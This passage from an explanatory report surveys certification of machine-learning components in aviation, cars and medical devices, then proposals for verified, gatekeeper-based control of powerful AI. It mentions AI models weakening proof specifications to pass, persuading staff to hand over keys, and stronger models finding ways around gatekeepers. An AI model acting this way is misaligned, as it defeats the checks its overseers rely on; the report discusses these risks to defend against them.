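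The applicant needs a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used in development. The applicant must also show that the model behaves stably throughout its domain, including in rare combinations of conditions. Christensen and colleagues point out that testing alone can't meet these objectives.

A team can do a good deal of this work while a stand-in still occupies the network's place. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, arrange some of EASA's early objectives in five steps:

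1. Describe who will use the system, for what, and what it can't do.
2. Define the conditions in which the whole system will operate.
3. Divide the system's functions among its components, and identify those that need machine learning.
4. Define the conditions for the learned component in finer detail, with the range and distribution of each quantity.
5. Work out what these conditions imply for the network's design, such as its inputs.

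EASA uses "operational design domain" for the component's conditions in step 4, while the car industry uses it for the whole vehicle's conditions in step 2. If the braking car were an aircraft system, step 2 might specify daylight, and step 4 would specify a range of brightness and how often each value occurs, so that the team could check whether its training images match. Werner and colleagues consider the objectives they cover mandatory in an assurance case but not enough to complete one. They note that EASA doesn't prescribe tools or methods for meeting these objectives.

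#### Rules and standards in late 2026

Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no certification process was available for AI-based systems in aviation. For individual projects, however, EASA can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the rules didn't foresee. EASA says it has already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the agency's AI programme manager had said a system for detecting other aircraft might receive its certificate early in 2026 and would then undergo continuous safety assessment in service.

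EASA is still preparing general rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual fields of aviation.

The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and to operations that may have no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August.

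The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It considers systems unsuitable if people can't understand and trace how they reach their outputs. A network that recognises objects in images would have trouble meeting that standard, even if it did well in tests.

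Applicants will also need an industry standard that sets out a development process in detail. Two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have worked on one since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the example applications and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in June 2027.

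The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a similarly gradual approach. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The FAA proposes to start with lower-risk uses, work within existing rules where possible and rely on industry standards. It has taken part in discussions of ED-324/ARP6983, so applicants in both the US and Europe may eventually be able to use that standard.

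EASA says that an AI tool used during development may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If engineers rely on the outputs without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. On that principle, an AI system that writes proofs for the program Lean to check might not need approval, but one that writes safety analyses would need extensive qualification if engineers accepted them without reading them.

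### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the method Borg and colleagues followed for their pedestrian-braking system, shows in more detail how much a team can complete before training. Completing AMLAS does not earn a system approval, but the method has informed official guidance on defence and healthcare. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its stages using a network that detects stop signs.

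| Stage | What the team does | Possible before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Derives the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle | All of it |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements for a model | All of it |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | All of it, in a first version |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The choice of method |
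| 5. Verification | Checks the chosen model with separate data and, where possible, proofs | The data and the test plan |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests it on the real hardware and plans its monitoring | The list of assumptions and the test plan |

In stage 1, the team asks how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then estimates how many signs the car will pass and how many images it will take of each. In the example, this leads to three requirements:

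- The network detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.
- It reports a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers can be judged only together with the rest of the car. At ten images per second, an error in 1% of images would produce a false stop-sign detection every ten seconds. The requirement is therefore safe only if the decision-making program waits for several detections before it stops the car.

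Stage 2 replaces the three requirements with one score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false signs and errors of position. In the example, the score must be at least 0.90 in all the listed weather and lighting conditions. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely represent safety, so the team has to show that a model with this score meets all three original requirements. This may be the weakest step of the example, because a good result on one kind of error can hide a poor result on another.

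The team can validate the requirements by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. The simulation doesn't need a trained model, because it can use a stand-in that makes as many mistakes as the requirements permit. If the simulated car then runs a stop sign, the requirements are too loose.

In stage 3, the team specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign damage and sign obstruction. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the team needs images of every one that can occur. The available photographs came from Germany, but the car would drive in Britain, so the team had to remove images of irrelevant signs. It also had too few images of heavy rain, so it added artificial ones.

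Training starts in stage 4. If several models meet the requirements, the team chooses the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. Stage 5 tests the model on images that the developers have never seen. These needn't be balanced, and Paterson and colleagues recommend including many difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team can also increase the fog step by step until the model fails, then compare that level with the fog expected on the road.

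Stage 6 begins when the model is ready for the car. If the car's small computer needs a version with rounded weights, the team repeats the verification on that computer. The team also repeats Stage 6 for every later update.

A stage finished before training may need to be revisited later. Paterson and colleagues describe software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After it was in use, it emerged that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This new hazard meant returning to the hazard analysis behind stage 1. An assessor can therefore review the first three stages early, but should expect to review parts of them again.

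### Changing a model after approval

Halldale quotes EASA as saying that, for now, a certified system may not learn while it operates. Developers must retrain the model elsewhere and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process, while the model in service is monitored for falling performance. Pilots therefore always fly with a fixed model, and each new version needs its own evidence.

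The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes in advance. Normally, the manufacturer of a medical device needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts:

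- The description of modifications says exactly what may change. For example, the manufacturer may retrain the model on images from a second brand of scanner.
- The modification protocol says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

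If a retrained model fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides a doctor or nurse in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. Its manufacturer used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The FDA's rule for this type of software requires a protocol that states the measures, acceptance criteria and methods for testing later changes.

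Such a plan works much like a contract for a replaceable component. The FDA reviews the requirements and the test once, and the manufacturer applies them to each new model, which makes the test very important. A set of test images becomes less reliable with every model checked against it, so a good protocol has to specify when the manufacturer will collect new images.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Either the provider or an independent body does the new assessment, depending on the kind of system. If a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented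 in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Under the original text, the requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

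The EU AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act treats cars in much the same way, so the maker of the braking car would meet these requirements through future vehicle rules.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Available for a part or unfinished system | What stays fixed | What may change | Who re-checks |
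|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-297 | Acceptance of modules, applications and the bench-tested system | The accepted version and the limits on its use | Any part, after an analysis of what the change affects | The applicant, then the authority |
| EASA, learned components | Special conditions for the project | The model while in service | The model, through documented offline updates | The applicant, under the authority's oversight |
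| ISO 26262 | Evidence against assumed requirements | The assumptions | The part, after an analysis of what the change affects | The supplier for the part, the car maker for the car |
| EU machinery law | A declaration of incorporation | The list of requirements already met | The part, with a new declaration if the list no longer holds | The maker of the complete machine |
| EU AI Act | No approval | The intended purpose and the documented plan for changes | Whatever is not a substantial modification | The provider or an independent body |
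| FDA change plan | Advice, but no authorisation | The intended use, the protocol and its pass marks | The changes described in the plan | The manufacturer; the FDA for all other significant changes |

Suppose the braking car's team wants to retrain its camera model every month on new daytime images. A plan like the FDA's would suit the team best, because it could release each model that passes the agreed tests. Under a process like EASA's, the team would have to document each release as a change and provide new evidence, and the cost might persuade it to retrain only once a year. Under either system, the team would need a new assessment if it wanted the car to brake at night, because the car had been accepted only for daytime use.

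## Proposals to verify general-purpose AI in stages

A team can write a contract for the braking car's camera model because the model performs a single task. A general-purpose model has no obvious contract, since it might both write software and advise a chemist. Some researchers still hope to reach safe general-purpose AI through a series of verified stages.

### The scaffolding strategy

*The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) proposes developing AI the way ancient builders made stone arches. A half-built arch can't stand on its own, so they laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch was complete. Similarly, people would first build limited AI systems that they can prove safe, then use them to design more powerful and less limited successors and to construct proofs that the successors are safe. The early systems would also help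 to model human values and forms of government.

The argument resembles a mathematical induction: the first system is safe, and each safe system leads to another. Omohundro doesn't list its premises, but it needs at least these:

1. People can build a first system that is provably safe and still capable enough to help.
2. Each system can help to build a successor and to find a proof about it.
3. Each proof covers the properties that matter at the next stage.
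4. Each proof describes the real machine and its surroundings accurately enough.
5. Nobody builds a dangerous system without such proofs in the meantime.

The third premise is easy to overlook. Suppose the first system only proves theorems, and its makers have shown that it can output only proofs that a checker accepts. They use it to design a second system, which runs an automated chemistry laboratory. The property they proved for the first system isn't enough for the second, because it doesn't rule out making a poison. Someone has to write a new requirement for the laboratory before anyone can prove that the system meets it. Each less limited system can do harm in ways its predecessor couldn't, so it needs additional requirements. Builders of arches don't have this problem, because they know the shape of the arch before they cut the wood for its temporary support.

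### Proofs from untrusted systems

Ten years later, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a more detailed plan in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). The plan no longer requires the system that writes a proof to be safe itself. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is simple. A 300-line program can check any proof written in MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and hardware would run the program only if the proof passed. Programs that come with such proofs are called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

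The plan has four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and expect AI to do most of the rest. They also expect that the programs in use will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would translate what a network has learned into ordinary code. If this translation requires understanding the network first, it is a long way off for large models. The compact proofs described earlier, which rely on that understanding, work only for very small networks.

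To satisfy the fifth premise, the plan calls for a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only programs that carry the required proofs. The standard would protect nuclear weapons and dangerous biology laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. It could stop a careless or malicious developer only if nearly every maker of such hardware adopted it.

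### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put similar ideas into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original aim, from early 2024, was to use AI under mathematical guarantees where mistakes are dangerous or expensive. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, which checks a proof before the AI's output can take effect. A gatekeeper resembles the switch in Simplex, except that the untrusted component must supply the evidence.

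Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The faster progress led ARIA to cancel a plan to fund specialised AI models for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the director, explains that he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the specialised models to software tools for modelling and proof.

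ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on software-controlled machines, though it let the existing projects finish. It turned to cybersecurity first, and in a funding call that ran until July 2026 it invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can specify exactly what a program may do with a message from the internet. Ammann also notes that in an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems. Such a firewall could block some attacks by a powerful AI, but it wouldn't show that the AI is safe. The programme's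 first applications are therefore more modest than its original goal, although Ammann still intends to move on to vehicles, medical devices and other physical systems.

### Deploying code in place of the model

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes that the most powerful networks discover algorithms and write them out as verified programs, and that people deploy the programs instead of the networks. He argues that if a scientist found a better way to steer a rocket, engineers would ask for the method as code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls.

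This reverses the usual replacement, because the trained network is the temporary component and conventional code takes its place. Where that works, it restores most of what conventional verification relies on, including proofs that engineers can repair after a small change. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their knowledge as code, but he gives no evidence. The camera model would be a hard case, because even a pedestrian detector written as ordinary code would lack a specification to verify it against.

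Tegmark also reported that when a person supplies the specification and AI writes both the code and the proof, the AI succeeds 82% of the time in Dafny, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny has a built-in verifier that fills in many proof steps. For the easier task of completing proofs about existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) shows that the 96% figure counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model reached 89.2%.

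Results differ between languages partly because the tasks differ. *AlgoVeri* therefore tests the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, about half the rate Tegmark gave for that language.

Later studies report higher rates on some tasks. These studies include *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

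| Study | Language | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breen and colleagues | Dafny | Complete the proofs of existing programs | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues | Dafny | Write code and proofs for competition problems | 56.4% overall, 28% of the hard ones |
| Sosso and colleagues | Lean | Write specification, code and proof for simple functions, leaving out faulty test problems | Up to 96.2% |
| *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* | Lean | Solve 100 software-verification tasks without special tools | 93 to 100 |
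| *Solving VeriContest* | Rust, with proofs in Lean | Prove every theorem in a set of programming problems | 100% |

The VeriContest proofs took a median of three minutes and cost about a dollar each. The programs are much smaller than seL4, so verifying a whole system could still be expensive. *Vero* (2026) tests AI on entire code repositories and counts only complete solutions, because the code may violate any requirement left unproved.

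### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 can be correctly proved to meet this specification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

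Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an existing method for generating verified Dafny code and tried it on a standard set of simple tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a guarantee that referred to a separate specification. In 94.7%, the code stated no guarantee about its result, so Dafny had checked little more than that the program would finish without certain errors. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the lack of a reference to a specification doesn't by itself make a proof empty, and the original method never asked for such guarantees. But someone who saw only the 99.1% figure could easily believe that nearly all the programs had been proved to do their job.

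Even a guarantee tied to a specification may not be enough. Every verified program in Vempaty and colleagues' own system had such a guarantee, yet 11% to 15% of these programs failed hidden tests.

Specifications can also omit requirements that everyone takes for granted. When Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified programs on the original competition tests, 38 passed and the other 89 ran out of time or memory. Converting Dafny into Python caused part of the delay, but the specifications also set no limit on running time. *P³* (2026) describes the same problem in programs whose running time grows exponentially. Braking logic that always makes the right decision but takes a minute to do so could satisfy a specification with no time limit.

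Leaving the specification to people doesn't solve the problem. Sosso and colleagues examined 161 human-written specifications from a test of verified programming and found 80 of them arguably wrong. The test's creators reviewed every finding and agreed. AI agents found the errors, often while failing to prove something that turned out to be false, so AI can help review specifications too. In 13 other cases, the agents and the test's creators interpreted the same instructions differently, and both readings were defensible, so only the person who wants the program can decide between them.

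If AI made proofs quick to produce, staged verification would still change a great deal. Even a small change to seL4 could require long proof repairs, and a team that could repeat its proofs overnight could change its design more often. But the team would have to stop the AI from making its task easier. Breen and colleagues' system, for example, rejects a proof if the AI has weakened the original specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove. Ammann expects people's work to shift towards checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Zheng and colleagues point out that for a requirement such as "maintain a safe distance", people first have to decide what counts as safe in each situation.

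### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about drones and DNA synthesisers as well as software. Critics objected in 2024 that mathematical proofs apply to descriptions of the world, and that nobody has a complete description. Engineers had used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, for example, but this could rule out only faults in the software and couldn't prove that the rover would land safely.

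Defenders of the plan answer that known physics predicts everyday phenomena extremely well, and that engineers can design machines to be easy to analyse. Nor does a proof have to predict every movement. If a weight hangs on an ideal spring of stiffness k, and its energy of motion and stretching is E, it can never move further from its resting point than

√(2E/k).

This is true for all time, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path. But the limit no longer holds if someone pushes the weight or the spring wears out, and the engineer can't use physics to predict whether either will happen. The defenders have the better case for a machine in a closed room, where engineers can control such influences, while the critics have the better case for a public road. There, the braking car's team can't prove where there will be ice, even if it can calculate how far the car slides on it.

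Predictions also need data about the starting conditions. The critics argue that predicting whether a new virus would harm someone would require an extremely detailed description of the human body. They note that mapping about a millionth of one brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Defenders reply that the plan doesn't need this prediction, because a biosafety board could approve a list of DNA sequences and a synthesiser could be proven to make only those.

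The reply works because comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology, but it supports a narrower claim than the original paper made. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of AI that would produce only biological designs "provably safe for humans". With a list, the proof shows only that the machine refuses any sequence not on the list, and the board has to judge whether the approved sequences are harmless.

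The critics also object that many serious threats are hard to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and no formal rule separates misleading uses from honest ones. A program might also do damage by sending a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown fault in someone else's computer. A proof that ruled this out would have to cover that computer as well.

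Defenders say they want to protect particular things, such as cryptographic keys and the chips that run AI, and to require a proof for any action an AI takes through protected equipment. They accept that older equipment, and AI systems hidden elsewhere, would remain dangerous for some time. On this point the critics are largely right. Verified protection for keys would be valuable, but an AI could still get a key by persuading an employee to hand it over. A proof must also be tied to the actual product, and Ammann lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in question.

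### Staging by what people can check

Zheng and colleagues propose a different order of work. In Omohundro's strategy, each stage has a more powerful system than the last. In theirs, each stage extends what people can specify and check, however powerful the model is:

1. AI helps with tasks where a separate program can check the result, such as translating code or proposing invariants.
2. Engineers combine contracts, tests and runtime limits into an argument about a whole system, and show that the argument survives the replacement of a component.
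3. Machines that act on their own operate under a safety case that people keep up to date with evidence from use.
4. Researchers verify foundation models, the large models behind general-purpose AI, directly. They begin with small models that guard other systems and with formal tasks such as mathematics, then move on to models for a single field.

Zheng and colleagues treat verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model as a distant challenge. They argue that people shouldn't have to wait for that verification before using such models in systems whose safety they can establish in other ways.

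This order fits the present situation better than Omohundro's, because powerful models already exist and nobody proved them safe first. A powerful model can take part even in the first stage, since a separate checker decides whether to accept its work. The verified programs of 2026 suggest that this stage is well under way. The second stage is much less certain, because it needs specifications for complete systems in the physical world. The agenda also does not make a model safe for uses that nobody can check yet. If a company lets a model negotiate contracts or advise patients, a verified program elsewhere in its business is no evidence that the model is safe for either use.

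### From a weaker model to a stronger one

A laboratory might use an AI adviser for a year without a dangerous incident and then want to install a much more capable one. Whether the old adviser's record counts as evidence about the new one depends on the claim it is used to support.

It counts for least when the safety case is that the model cannot do something dangerous. Lee and colleagues explain that developers discover a model's capabilities after training, and that behaviour can change qualitatively as models grow. Results on the verified programming test that Sosso and colleagues examined show how quickly such a claim can become outdated. In the original 2025 study, the best systems completed 1 of 161 problems from start to finish. By May 2026, newer systems completed up to 59 under the same rules. The test's faulty specifications had also made it harder to pass, so a low score was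 weaker evidence of inability than it seemed.

Extrapolating from earlier models can help but can also mislead. Dalrymple said in November 2025 that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. A safety case based on such expectations would have underestimated the capabilities of each new model.

Another kind of claim compares the new model with the old one. Lee and colleagues describe safety cases that argue a system is no worse than an existing system or human practice, even though nobody formally certified that baseline. As with miles driven before an update, the old adviser's record is evidence for the new model's safety only if the laboratory has separate reason to believe that the new model is no more dangerous. Greater capability is not such a reason, because a new adviser that makes fewer mistakes in chemistry may also be better at explaining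 how to make a poison.

Evidence about a gatekeeper is easier to reuse when the model is replaced. If the laboratory has proved that its equipment accepts only a fixed list of procedures, the proof doesn't depend on which model sends the requests. Tests of the gatekeeper may not carry over, because the old adviser, like the stub that reported exact distances, may never have produced the dangerous cases. A more capable model could find a harmful combination of permitted procedures that the old model never proposed and the people who wrote the list didn't foresee.

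When a laboratory replaces the adviser with a stronger model, the gatekeeper's earlier failures are a better guide to how it will perform than its earlier successes. If the weaker model found a way around the gatekeeper, the laboratory should assume that the stronger one can find it too, and repair the gatekeeper before installing the new model. If the weaker model found none, the laboratory still has to test the gatekeeper with an attacker at least as capable as the new adviser.
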